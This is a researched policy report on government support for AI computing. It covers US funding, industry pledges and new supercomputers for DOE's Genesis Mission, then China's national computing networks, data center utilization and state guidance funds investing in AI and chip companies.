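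The House Appropriations Committee says its bill increases support for AI and high-performance computing, including the Genesis Mission. The committee also wanted more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union's newsletter (AGU (2026)).

The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft, released on November 12, recommends a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026). A ceiling limits what DOE may spend on the mission and does not necessarily add to the department's budget. It could protect other research by preventing DOE from moving unlimited amounts into Genesis.

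In the meantime, DOE is working under a stopgap law that keeps spending at the 2026 level and expires on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should. He called Congress his highest priority and said he was giving members demonstrations and technical help.

On the day the White House announced the $5 billion, Kratsios told lawmakers that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Trump had asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). That proposed one-year cut to NSF is almost as large as the whole federal commitment to Genesis.

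Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Joe Biden, told Liu that the Genesis awards were worthwhile but could not replace NSF, which funded much of the early research behind today's AI. An NSF representative told Liu that the two agencies' work was complementary.

### The dispute over diverted research funds

Scientists began to worry about their budgets even before Trump signed the Genesis order. On November 20, 2025, DOE announced the Office of AI and Quantum and a separate fusion office. The science journalist Cho reported fears that DOE would create both from parts of the Office of Science.

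The most specific claims that money was diverted from other research come from Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software. On its blog, Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories were told in March that money for their students, young researchers and experiments would fall by about a third in fiscal 2026. Congress had rejected Trump's proposed cuts for that year, so Almeida blamed DOE for moving the money to Genesis. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* put the fall in nuclear physics research grants at 18 percent and also blamed the rising cost of running large facilities.

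A company blog is a weak source for either figure, and the two don't match. Official figures support part of the story. Congress increased the nuclear physics budget from $826 million in fiscal 2025 to $866 million in 2026, or about 5 percent. If research grants in the field shrank that year despite the increase, facility costs, Genesis, or both could be the reason.

DOE documents also show that existing programs support the mission. *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the DOE Office of Science's call for research proposals, lists nuclear physics and six other established science programs. The office issued the call jointly with five other DOE offices, including those for nuclear energy and environmental cleanup.

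On November 20, Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis."

Both sides could be partly right, because they may mean different things by "diverting". If the nuclear physics program gives $1 million to a Genesis team that uses AI to analyze collisions of atomic nuclei, DOE has spent the money on nuclear physics, as Congress intended. But a group that studies the same collisions without AI might lose its grant, and from its point of view DOE has diverted the money.

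DOE paid for Genesis mostly from its regular budget, which very likely displaced some other work, though how much is much less clear. DOE could show how much by publishing what each program spent on grants outside Genesis before and after the mission began, and how many expiring grants each program renewed.

IFP, which supports the mission, has advised DOE not to put "all of its chips" into Genesis. Some fields don't yet have the data or instruments that AI needs, and small early investments by DOE contributed to later advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. With more money from Congress, DOE could expand Genesis without taking funds from other programs.

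### The companies' $2.4 billion

Companies contribute mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced that the consortium's members had committed more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. Google committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the small units of text that companies charge for when customers use a model.

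By October the pledges had grown to $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion and AMD $500 million, together more than 60 percent of the total. OpenAI promised $200 million, and the other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, promised about $700 million combined.

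The October figure must include most of the pledges in the July figure, because in November Wilkinson put the total from industry at $2.5 billion. Adding the two figures would count those pledges twice.

The real value of the pledges is also unclear, because neither DOE nor the White House explained in these announcements how the companies priced their contributions. A company would normally use its list prices, which are higher than its costs.

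Suppose a company pledges $100 million in credits, and each dollar's worth costs it 40 cents to provide. If researchers use all the credits, the company spends $40 million. If they use only half before the credits expire, the company spends $20 million and the researchers receive services with a list price of $50 million. Those services may be worth less than that to them, because people use more of something when it is free. In the second case, the gift could reasonably be measured as $100 million pledged, $50 million received at list price, or $20 million spent, but only the $100 million would appear in a headline.

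AI prices have also been falling quickly, so a pledge in dollars buys more each year, while a pledge of a fixed number of tokens loses market value. A $2.4 billion pledge therefore can't be compared directly with $2.4 billion from Congress, which DOE could also spend on salaries, equipment or electricity.

IFP reports that consortium members get access to DOE's data, expertise and infrastructure in return. By the time of its analysis, at least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed memorandums of understanding with DOE. Such memorandums usually state the parties' intentions and leave firm obligations to later contracts. By November, the consortium had grown to about 70 members.

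Data may be the most valuable thing AI developers get in return. The laboratories have measurements from instruments that no company owns, and scientists who can tell whether a model's answer makes sense. Free credits also help companies win customers, because a research group that builds its software around one company's model may keep paying for it after the credits run out.

Companies can also receive federal money. DOE required large teams applying for Genesis awards to include a private-sector partner, and companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 projects. IFP argues that the partnerships should help publicly funded scientists use private resources and learn from industry, "rather than simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry."

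DOE depends on these companies for general-purpose models, which researchers reach through the Model Access Gateway. IFP argues that many of the national challenges will also need specialized models. Industry has so far led in those too. IFP advises DOE to support a new model only if it adds something, for example by making the parameters public, training scientists or using knowledge that only the laboratories have. Genesis-Science-1 could meet this condition, although a company is training it.

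### The new supercomputers

In October 2025, a month before Trump launched the mission, DOE announced partnerships for four new computers at two of its laboratories. Nvidia and Oracle would supply two machines to Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and AMD would supply the chips for two at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The announced plans were:

| Computer | Laboratory | Accelerators | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
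| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Early 2026; now online |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | No date given at the time |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028, open to users in 2029 |

Lux and Equinox are meant to give scientists AI computing power quickly. Discovery is the successor to Frontier and will also run traditional simulations. Solstice, by far the largest of the three AI machines, would have 100,000 modern accelerators, ten times as many as CAICT considers necessary for training a large base model.

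DOE usually buys its supercomputers, but it partnered with companies on some of these. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing a DOE official, that DOE would host the AMD machines, the companies would provide the hardware and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. DOE also described the Argonne project as a public-private partnership. The laboratories get new machines sooner than the normal budget process would allow, and the companies get a site with power, cooling and experienced staff.

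The arrangement also makes the term "DOE's supercomputer" ambiguous. A company that paid for the hardware may own some or all of it, and can expect to use its share of the computing time for its own purposes. DOE has long let companies use its computers, but they usually apply for time alongside universities and laboratories, and DOE selects the projects. A company with a guaranteed share would not need to compete for time, and could perhaps train a commercial model at a national laboratory without the government commissioning or selecting the project.

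DOE still has to pay to run the machines. The $1.2 billion request was mainly for this, covering operations and laboratory upgrades for Lux, Equinox and Solstice, along with some quantum computing. Both chambers rejected the request, so DOE will probably have to find much of the money within its science budget, where the computers compete with other research for funding. Liu reported that Gil has been particularly vocal about the government's lack of AI supercomputing capacity.

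IFP doubts that DOE can close the gap alone, because companies have invested more than $100 billion in new data centers. It suggests that DOE consider coordinating projects and reducing their risk for others. The partnerships at Argonne and Oak Ridge already partly follow this approach.

### Private data centers on federal land

DOE also wants companies to build their own AI data centers on its land. In July 2025 it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a history of nuclear work, and DOE owns far more land there than it currently needs. Developers are supposed to lease the land and pay for the buildings and, usually, for new power plants.

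The offer could save developers time, because it can take years to find a large site with a good grid connection and get the permits. DOE's sites already have some energy infrastructure, roads and security. In exchange, the government can collect rent and may get computing power close to its laboratories.

By late July 2026, NNSA had selected the engineering contractor Amentum to develop an AI data center and energy project at Savannah River, according to a DOE announcement listed in AIP's newsletter. This is an early step, well before anyone trains a model there.

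The government has less control over a data center on leased land than over a shared supercomputer. It can set lease conditions on security, construction or energy use, but the tenant decides which models to train and who can use them unless the lease also reserves computing time for DOE. Leasing land is the first of the five forms of state support and involves the government least.

### Sponsor, customer or host?

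The US government sponsors the research in the Genesis Mission. It chooses the projects, pays most of their costs and can set conditions on the awards. The projects are scientific research that uses AI, and few of them would advance general-purpose models.

The government is closer to a customer for frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed their models with private money and, for now, are giving researchers some access through credits at their own expense. If the credits run out and DOE starts paying for the same access, it will become an ordinary customer.

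The government mainly hosts the new computers and data centers, although it pays part of the cost at the laboratories. Of its roles, this one could bring it closest to directly sponsoring a frontier model. DOE would become a direct sponsor if it used its share of Solstice to train such a model or gave that share to a company to do so. The chips would be the same whether or not DOE did this, so the agreements on who gets the computing time matter more than the number of GPUs.

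## How do China's national computing networks work?

China is linking its data centers so that a customer in one province can rent computing power in another. By the fall of 2026, officials could monitor most of the country's AI computing, and a national marketplace offered some of it for rent. Moving jobs automatically between operators was still mostly a plan. The networks can't combine scattered data centers into one machine for training a frontier model, so China is building larger individual clusters for that purpose.

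### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's AI companies are in the east, where new data centers are expensive. The west has more land, wind and sunshine, and parts of it are cool enough to save on air conditioning. Under the East Data, West Computing program, operators build data centers in the west for customers in the east.

The NDRC put the idea into a plan in March 2020, and a pilot began in Gansu province that September. The national program launched on February 17, 2022, with an order to build eight hubs and ten data center clusters. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the program as China's fourth national transfer project, after earlier ones for water, electricity and gas.

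| Hub | Data center clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The hubs coordinate the work across regions, and the data centers in the clusters do the computing. The first three hubs in the table are in the east, and the other five are in the west.

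Inner Mongolia shows why companies go along with the policy. Green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A data center that constantly draws 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each 0.1 yuan off the price per kilowatt-hour saves it almost 88 million yuan a year. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026.

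Some computing work has to stay close to the customer. In *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, Wang and Wu (2026) quote Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, comparing remote surgery to an ambulance that needs the emergency lane, while model training and film rendering can wait in ordinary traffic. They also report that the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity by the end of March 2026, a figure that includes the eastern hubs as well as the western ones. The city of Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers that serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com and handle urgent work for the capital.

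Even well-located data centers did not work together, because regions had mostly built their own to different standards. Guiyang Daily (2026) describes the result as "computing islands". In 2023 the NDRC therefore issued a policy that tied East Data, West Computing to a second goal, building a national integrated computing network.

Much of the early work went into cables, and by the end of 2025 operators had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs. NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said in China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) that data could travel between any two hubs, or from any province to a hub, in less than 20 milliseconds. Li described the current layout as "8+10+3", where the 3 refers to newly added zones in which planners coordinate data centers with power supply.

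### Four networks with similar names

Several organizations run or plan a "national" computing network. They overlap, but they do different jobs:

| Network | Main organizations | Purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National integrated computing network | NDRC and National Data Administration | Overall plan for locations, standards, monitoring and scheduling | Eight hubs and ten clusters |
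| Computing interconnection nodes | MIIT | Common codes, interfaces and trading rules | One national node in service, 17 regional nodes approved |
| National Supercomputing Internet | Supercomputing and AI centers, with the server maker Sugon | Online access to computing for research and industry | More than 30 centers connected |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory's network | Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen | Test system for monitoring and scheduling | Monitoring most AI capacity; scheduling center in development |

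The NDRC's network is the broadest and least concrete. It is largely a policy under which other bodies do the building. The National Data Administration coordinates it, and a national standards committee has issued nine technical documents that computing centers can follow.

MIIT's nodes are meant to make different operators' equipment recognizable to one another. A Shanghai government notice (2026) describes one national node, with regional and industry nodes below it. All of them use the same identification codes, technical interfaces and trading rules. In its action plan for connecting computing resources (*算力互联互通行动计划*), MIIT cites the NDRC's 2023 policy as one basis for this system. The two agencies are therefore formally working on the same project, although both are setting standards.

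The National Supercomputing Internet is closer to an ordinary online service. Its core node in Zhengzhou has more than 60,000 Chinese-made accelerators and has been in use since April 2026, according to CCTV's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026). The whole network has about 200,000 GPU cards and three million processor cores, and runs scientific simulations as well as AI.

Peng Cheng Laboratory, a public research institute, has a system mainly for observing and testing. By June 2026 the system was collecting live data on about 1,370 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, or 72 percent of the national total. It covers all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. Yu Yue, a researcher at the laboratory, said in Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) that the team was still developing a control center that could send any type of job across the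 network.

### How one job moves through the system

In May 2026 Huanqiu described a biology laboratory in Zhengzhou that uses the Supercomputing Internet to design antibody drugs. The researchers need to simulate the shapes of molecules, which suits a traditional supercomputer, and run an AI model with around ten billion parameters, which suits accelerators. No network yet takes every job in China automatically from start to finish, so the steps below combine the services that different networks offer:

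1. **Registration.** The owner of a data center registers its equipment through one of MIIT's nodes and receives a unique code from the national node. The code identifies the equipment on every platform that follows the common rules. The owner can then offer it for rent.
2. **Monitoring.** The center sends regular data about its capacity and workload. A platform needs this information because a center with the right chips is no use to the laboratory if they are busy all week.
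3. **Matching.** The researchers describe what they need in ordinary language. On the Supercomputing Internet, software splits the job into parts and looks for suitable computers. China Mobile, which runs its own scheduling platform, assigns jobs by urgency, budget and the type of chip they require.
4. **Data transfer.** The laboratory sends its files to the chosen center. Ten terabytes take about 22 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and 13 minutes over one that is a hundred times faster. For a large job, a nearby center can therefore finish sooner than a faster one far away.
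5. **Execution.** The center puts the job in a queue and runs it. In the antibody project, the simulation proposes and checks shapes while the AI model evaluates candidates, so the two kinds of computer have to exchange results often.
6. **Billing.** The laboratory pays for what it used. Providers can charge for time on a chip, or for tokens if the customer only runs an existing model. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that industry experts expect token billing to create a market for new platform companies.

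Huanqiu reports that the network shortened the antibody calculations from a month to a week. The cause of the speedup is hard to know, because automating the steps between simulation and AI would save time even within one building, and so would renting more processors.

The China Computing Power Platform, a national service that is connecting the provincial platforms, has a marketplace that works in a similar way. By September 2026 the marketplace had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 providers, more than 2,000 computing products and over 300 AI models, National Business Daily (2026) reported from an industry conference in Langfang. These numbers count registrations and listings, so they don't measure how much computing customers bought.

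### Gao Wen's three stages

The analogy with electricity describes a distant goal. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, presented a roadmap with three stages at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reported:

| Stage | What the network can do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pooling | List the country's computing resources in one database and update it in real time | About 70 percent complete in July 2026 |
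| 2. Limited scheduling | Coordinate jobs within companies or between cooperating firms | The next five years |
| 3. Seamless use | Move jobs among many providers without users knowing where the work takes place | One or two decades |

The 70 percent of China's AI computers described as "pooled" are listed in a database. The state has not taken control of them, and their owners have not offered all of them for rent. A company might report that its data center is half idle and still refuse to run a competitor's jobs.

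Other official statements suggest more progress. In September, two months after Gao's talk, MIIT announced that China had achieved integrated monitoring of computing nationwide. The China Computing Power Platform was then still connecting the provinces, so "nationwide" probably describes the system's reach and doesn't mean that it monitors every machine.

MIIT's action plan also has a faster timetable than Gao's. By 2028, the ministry aims to connect most of the computing that providers offer to the public, using common standards, and to begin forming an internet of computing where users can find and obtain capacity on demand. The two timetables could both be right if connection comes first and automatic scheduling later. Gao's estimate is the better guide to when the network might resemble a power grid, because his laboratory is building the scheduling system and has little reason to overstate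 how long the work will take.

### Why computing is harder to share than electricity

Unlike electricity, computing power from different sources isn't interchangeable, mainly because the chips differ. Developers write and tune their software for a particular type of accelerator, and a program that runs well on Nvidia's GPUs may need weeks of work before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips. China has many types to support. Nine kinds of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review in May 2026 alone.

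The government's targets suggest how difficult it is to connect computing centers. In its call for new computing technologies, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) asked applicants to develop a system that could manage different kinds of chips in at least five centers by 2026. That would be a useful demonstration, but China has hundreds of centers. The ministry also wanted a way for operators to verify one another's identity and control access, because a center that accepts jobs from strangers risks being attacked.

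Moving data between eastern and western China is a separate difficulty. Xinwen Lianbo reported in June 2026 that the fiber connecting the two regions was struggling to keep up with the growth of computing. China Telecom is laying new cables along high-speed railways, which provide shorter and better protected routes than the highways it used before. Each new cable carries 16 times as much data as one from the previous generation.

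Adding fiber lets a network carry more data, but a signal still needs at least 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometers, because light travels only about 200 kilometers per millisecond through glass fiber. This delay hardly matters for a chatbot, but it can be a serious problem when thousands of chips have to exchange results many times a minute.

### Why linked centers are not one frontier cluster

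The Supercomputing Internet has about as many accelerators as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, but they are spread over more than 30 centers instead of being at one site. This makes little difference for thousands of separate jobs but an enormous difference for a single frontier training run.

Developers typically divide training data among groups of accelerators. Each group calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the groups then combine their results before starting the next round. If two centers train a model with a trillion parameters and use 16 bits for each change, each center has to send 16 trillion bits to the other per round. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed China is now introducing on its main routes, this takes 40 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds and the accelerators have to wait for the exchange, they are idle 80 percent of the time.

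Inside a single cluster, thousands of short, fast connections share this work, and delays are much shorter. In its 2025 call, MIIT asked for a network chip that adds no more than 30 microseconds of delay. The 20-millisecond delay between hubs is more than 600 times as long.

Engineers can reduce the problem by compressing the changes, exchanging them less often, or sending one set while the chips calculate the next. They can also install many fast links between two sites. With such methods, a developer could reasonably train a large model in a few well-connected centers that use the same chips. MIIT is funding research on networks for this purpose. Thirty centers with different chips and owners would be far harder to use, because the slowest would delay the rest and a fault in any of them could interrupt the run.

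Even one large cluster is difficult to keep running. In the same call, MIIT sought a system that could train models on 10,000 accelerators for at least 30 days while losing no more than 5 percent of that time. Its offer of support suggests that Chinese operators were not doing this routinely in early 2025.

National capacity is therefore better suited to training many medium-sized models. In March 2026 it was enough to train dozens of models with hundreds of billions of parameters at once, according to Huanqiu.

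### How busy are the data centers?

The main economic argument for the networks is that they make use of idle machines. In 2021 the government set a target for operators to use 60 percent of their data center racks by 2023. The official utilization rate for computing facilities was 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026).

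It is unclear what this number measures. In China, "utilization" can mean the share of racks that contain servers, as in the 2021 target, or the share of time the chips are working. If a center has filled 71 of its 100 racks and the chips in them are busy half the time, it could report 71 percent by the first measure while using only about 36 percent of the computing capacity it would have with full racks.

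Some centers could also be mostly idle despite the 71.4 percent average. If the busiest three-quarters of the country's capacity ran at 90 percent, the rest would run at about 16 percent. CAICT found uneven use in 2025, which makes such a gap plausible. People's Daily wrote in October 2026 that regional development was still "markedly uneven" and that moving work between regions faced several practical obstacles.

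The strongest claim for the networks comes from two Sugon executives, who have said that the Supercomputing Internet once used less than half of its capacity and now runs at full load. They credit better scheduling, which shifts jobs between centers and away from peak hours. Sugon sells the equipment and helps run the network, so it has an interest in the result.

By March 2026, AI models in China were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier. This growth in demand could have filled many of the centers without any national network. A fairer test would compare centers that joined the Supercomputing Internet with similar ones that didn't, over the same months and by the same measure.

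Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has warned that companies are building data centers too far ahead of demand and may leave them idle (Tom's Hardware, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, June 2026). His warning deserves some weight because SMIC makes chips for these data centers and profits from their construction.

Officials acknowledge a problem but defend the expansion. At a conference in September 2026, MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, said the next step would include using computing more efficiently, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said there that the focus of policy had shifted from building facilities to whether businesses could find and use them. One response is to create "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small companies.

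Guo Liang, another CAICT engineer, told People's Daily that the government had set its high targets for 2030 with medium- and long-term needs in mind. This is reasonable if demand keeps growing, since a large data center takes years to plan and build. But accelerators lose value quickly, and chips that sit unused for three years may by then be much slower than new ones.

Scheduling can't fix every case. If a small city bought chips that few developers know how to program, the network makes them easier to find but no more useful. Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, found a more promising approach. A satellite company built a receiving station next to the city's AI computing center so that it can use the center to process images as soon as they arrive. The center also has cheap hydropower.

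### The "six networks" and larger clusters

On April 28, 2026, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for stronger planning and construction of "six networks", covering computing, water, electricity, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. China's cabinet, the State Council, repeated the call on May 9. The National Data Administration followed on May 19 with a work plan to speed up development of the computing network (Cheng, 2026, *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network*).

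The decision gives computing a higher political rank than an ordinary industry program and makes it easier for local officials to get projects approved and funded. The decision doesn't show how much the state will spend on AI. The NDRC expected investment in the six networks and related areas to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026, but this total includes dams, power lines and sewers.

Zhu (2026), in *系统推进“六张网”规划建设，国常会再部署*, reported that the central government had also assigned 800 billion yuan to 1,417 major projects. Zhu's examples were projects for transport, water, city pipes and restoring the Yangtze basin, and none involved computing. The State Council returned to the subject on July 20 and told officials to balance construction with use and pay more attention to management.

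In its new five-year plan, MIIT separately forecasts 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by the end of 2030. Information infrastructure normally includes phone and fiber networks, so only part of the money is for AI. Much of the investment will presumably come from companies, including the state-owned carriers.

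The part of the plan most relevant to training frontier models is MIIT's call for operators to build larger individual clusters, in stages from 10,000 accelerators to more than 100,000. China already had 52 facilities with over 10,000 accelerators in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). In August, National Business Daily reported that the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators had gone into use.

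A cluster of this size could do what the networks cannot, if its chips are good enough and it runs reliably. Whether building it counts as sponsoring a frontier model depends on who uses it and on what terms.

### The 2 trillion yuan draft

On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a much more centralized program. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, who described these main features:

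- China would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years.
- State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them and connect them by 2028.
- Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips.
- The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with bank loans and private capital in addition.

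The total could be 5 trillion yuan or more if the program also covered the power grid. Bloomberg's sources said discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

In *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), the research firm Trivium China pointed out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, when they launched guidelines for data infrastructure and projected that the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. It also called the amount "peanuts", because it comes to roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were on course to invest $760 billion in 2026 alone.

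Trivium China is probably right that the number was less surprising than it seemed. But a projection of total investment can include private money, while Bloomberg described a program that the state would mostly finance. The role of the carriers and the 80 percent rule also go beyond the 2025 figure. The comparison with American companies somewhat overstates the gap, since data centers cost less to build in China and the draft excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

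The 80 percent rule is ambiguous because the reports don't explain what the percentage measures. If a network had 80 Chinese chips and 20 foreign chips that were each four times as fast, it would be 80 percent Chinese by number but only half Chinese by computing power. A measure based on cost could give another result, especially if it included buildings, cables and cooling.

China had already introduced similar rules. In August 2025 it required data centers to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, and by November it had barred foreign accelerators from state-funded projects, according to Tom's Hardware. The draft would therefore change little for state-funded projects unless it replaced the ban with a looser rule. It would matter more for any data centers in the network without state funding.

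Chip supply may limit the network more than money does. SMIC's most advanced stable production lines were running at over 93 percent of capacity in June, and Huawei was short of the high-speed memory its accelerators need. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers will meet about 76 percent of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030. The state network could still reach 80 percent if it had first claim on those chips, but private companies would then have fewer to buy.

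As of early December 2026, the government had not announced that it had adopted the draft. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the NDRC's spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, and promised coordination and policy guidance. In July the NDRC was still preparing plans for the six networks. In October the Communist Party's cyberspace commission issued a national plan for digital development that calls for faster construction of the computing network. Yicai's account of that plan, *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026), mentions neither a budget nor a quota for Chinese technology.

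The government may still approve the draft, or carry out parts of it without publishing a single document. Some parts are already happening. State carriers are building very large data centers, and China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI capacity. The restrictions on foreign chips took effect before the draft existed. The government has not decided how much central money to provide or how much control would come with it.

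If the state adopted the whole draft, it would finance and largely operate a national supply of AI computing. Bloomberg found it unclear how the network would work alongside the private data centers of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. These companies develop some of China's leading models and could continue to train them on their own machines.

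## How does the Chinese state invest in AI chips, computing and model companies?

The Chinese state invests in AI companies mainly through guidance funds, which buy shares alongside other investors. Its largest national fund has backed chipmakers since 2014. In 2026 state investors also bought into the developers of some of China's best models, including DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose low-cost models became famous in early 2025. State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's October funding round, or roughly 28.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion). They hold around 5 percent of the company and have almost no voting rights.

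### How a guidance fund works

In a private equity fund, limited partners provide the money, a general partner runs the fund and chooses the investments, and they share the returns, as the economist Lan Xiaohuan explains in The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. The limited partners can lose only what they put in. A guidance fund has a government among its limited partners, and it is supposed to help an industry or region as well as earn a return.

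Many guidance funds invest in companies indirectly, by putting money into smaller funds whose managers pick the companies. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025), a legal guide, notes that guidance funds typically require these managers to invest in a particular local area.

The public money can come from the ordinary budget, special-purpose government revenue or the budget for state-owned companies. A government can also have a state-owned company invest on its behalf. These sources are listed in Fujian province's fund rules (2025), under which government departments should generally stay out of daily management and not choose individual projects. Practice can differ, however; a lawyer told ION Analytics, a financial news service, that the Beijing government had significant influence over one city-backed fund's strategy and choice of assets.

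Xiamen's measures on government investment funds (2025) set targets and limits for two funds of 5 billion yuan each. For the first, which covers AI, biomedicine and low-altitude aviation, the city picks three to five investment firms and compares how well they develop companies and bring projects to Xiamen. The results help decide which firms get more public money. The second fund must put at least 30 percent of its money directly into very young companies. Public money can make up to 70 percent of the smaller funds it supports, which can run for up to 12 years.

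Under a 70 percent limit on public money, other investors must provide at least 30 of every 100 yuan. Those investors may also be state-owned, so a fund can attract plenty of outside money without any private investors.

A fund exits by selling its shares, usually after the company lists on a stock exchange. It can also sell them to another investor, or back to the company or its founder. Exiting often takes years. The China Internet Investment Fund, a national fund, led a 600 million yuan investment in the speech technology company Unisound in 2018, and Unisound listed in Hong Kong in 2025. Funds can't guarantee a return, but a lawyer told ION Analytics that many state investors expect side agreements that let them exit early in special circumstances.

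In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council issued its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* to address several known problems. Cities had used funds to poach companies from one another, some managers were incompetent or too afraid of losses, and officials interfered in individual investments. Under the guidelines, governments judge a fund by its overall performance instead of a single project or year (Guo, Chen and colleagues, *Alternative Funds 2025*, 2025). The guidelines also oppose creating funds just to lure businesses to an area (KrASIA, *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*).

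The State Council tightened the rules again in June 2026. Counties may no longer set up new government funds, except in special cases, and officials are to merge funds that overlap or perform badly. The credit rating agency Dagong (2026) adds that the rules target disguised debt, in which a fund appears to buy shares in a company but the company has promised to repay the money as if it were a loan.

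### The main funds

These are some of the largest or most relevant funds:

| Fund | Started | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund ("Big Fund"), third phase | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chips and the equipment and materials to make them |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan | AI companies only |
| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | December 2025 | 100 billion yuan from the central government | Young technology companies |
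| China Internet Investment Fund | January 2017 | 100 billion yuan planned, 30.1 billion paid in | Internet and digital companies, including AI |
| China Mobile's industry chain fund | 2022 | 26 billion yuan | Companies useful to China Mobile, mostly in AI, quantum technology and robotics |
| Shanghai's funds for leading industries | July 2024 | 100 billion yuan, about 22.5 billion for AI | Chips, biomedicine, AI and future industries |
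| Beijing's high-tech industry funds | 2023 | 100 billion yuan, 10 billion for AI | AI, robotics, medicine and other industries |

The funds' sizes can't simply be added together, because some money would be counted twice. The third Big Fund supplied 60 billion yuan of the AI fund's money and is its only limited partner, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an investment blog's comparison of state funds. Some of the totals are also plans or commitments that investors pay in over several years.

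Reuters reported in May 2024, citing the company registry, that the finance ministry was the third Big Fund's largest shareholder, with about 17 percent. Five of the largest state banks held about 6 percent each. The third fund is slightly larger than the first two combined, which raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and about 204 billion in 2019. Its main purpose is to make China less dependent on foreign chip technology, which also matters for AI because Chinese accelerators are in short supply.

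The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund works through three regional funds, can run for 20 years, and mainly targets start-ups worth less than 500 million yuan. DeepSeek was worth about 700 times that much when it first took outside money, so the fund is of little use for buying into an established model developer, though it might help to create a new one.

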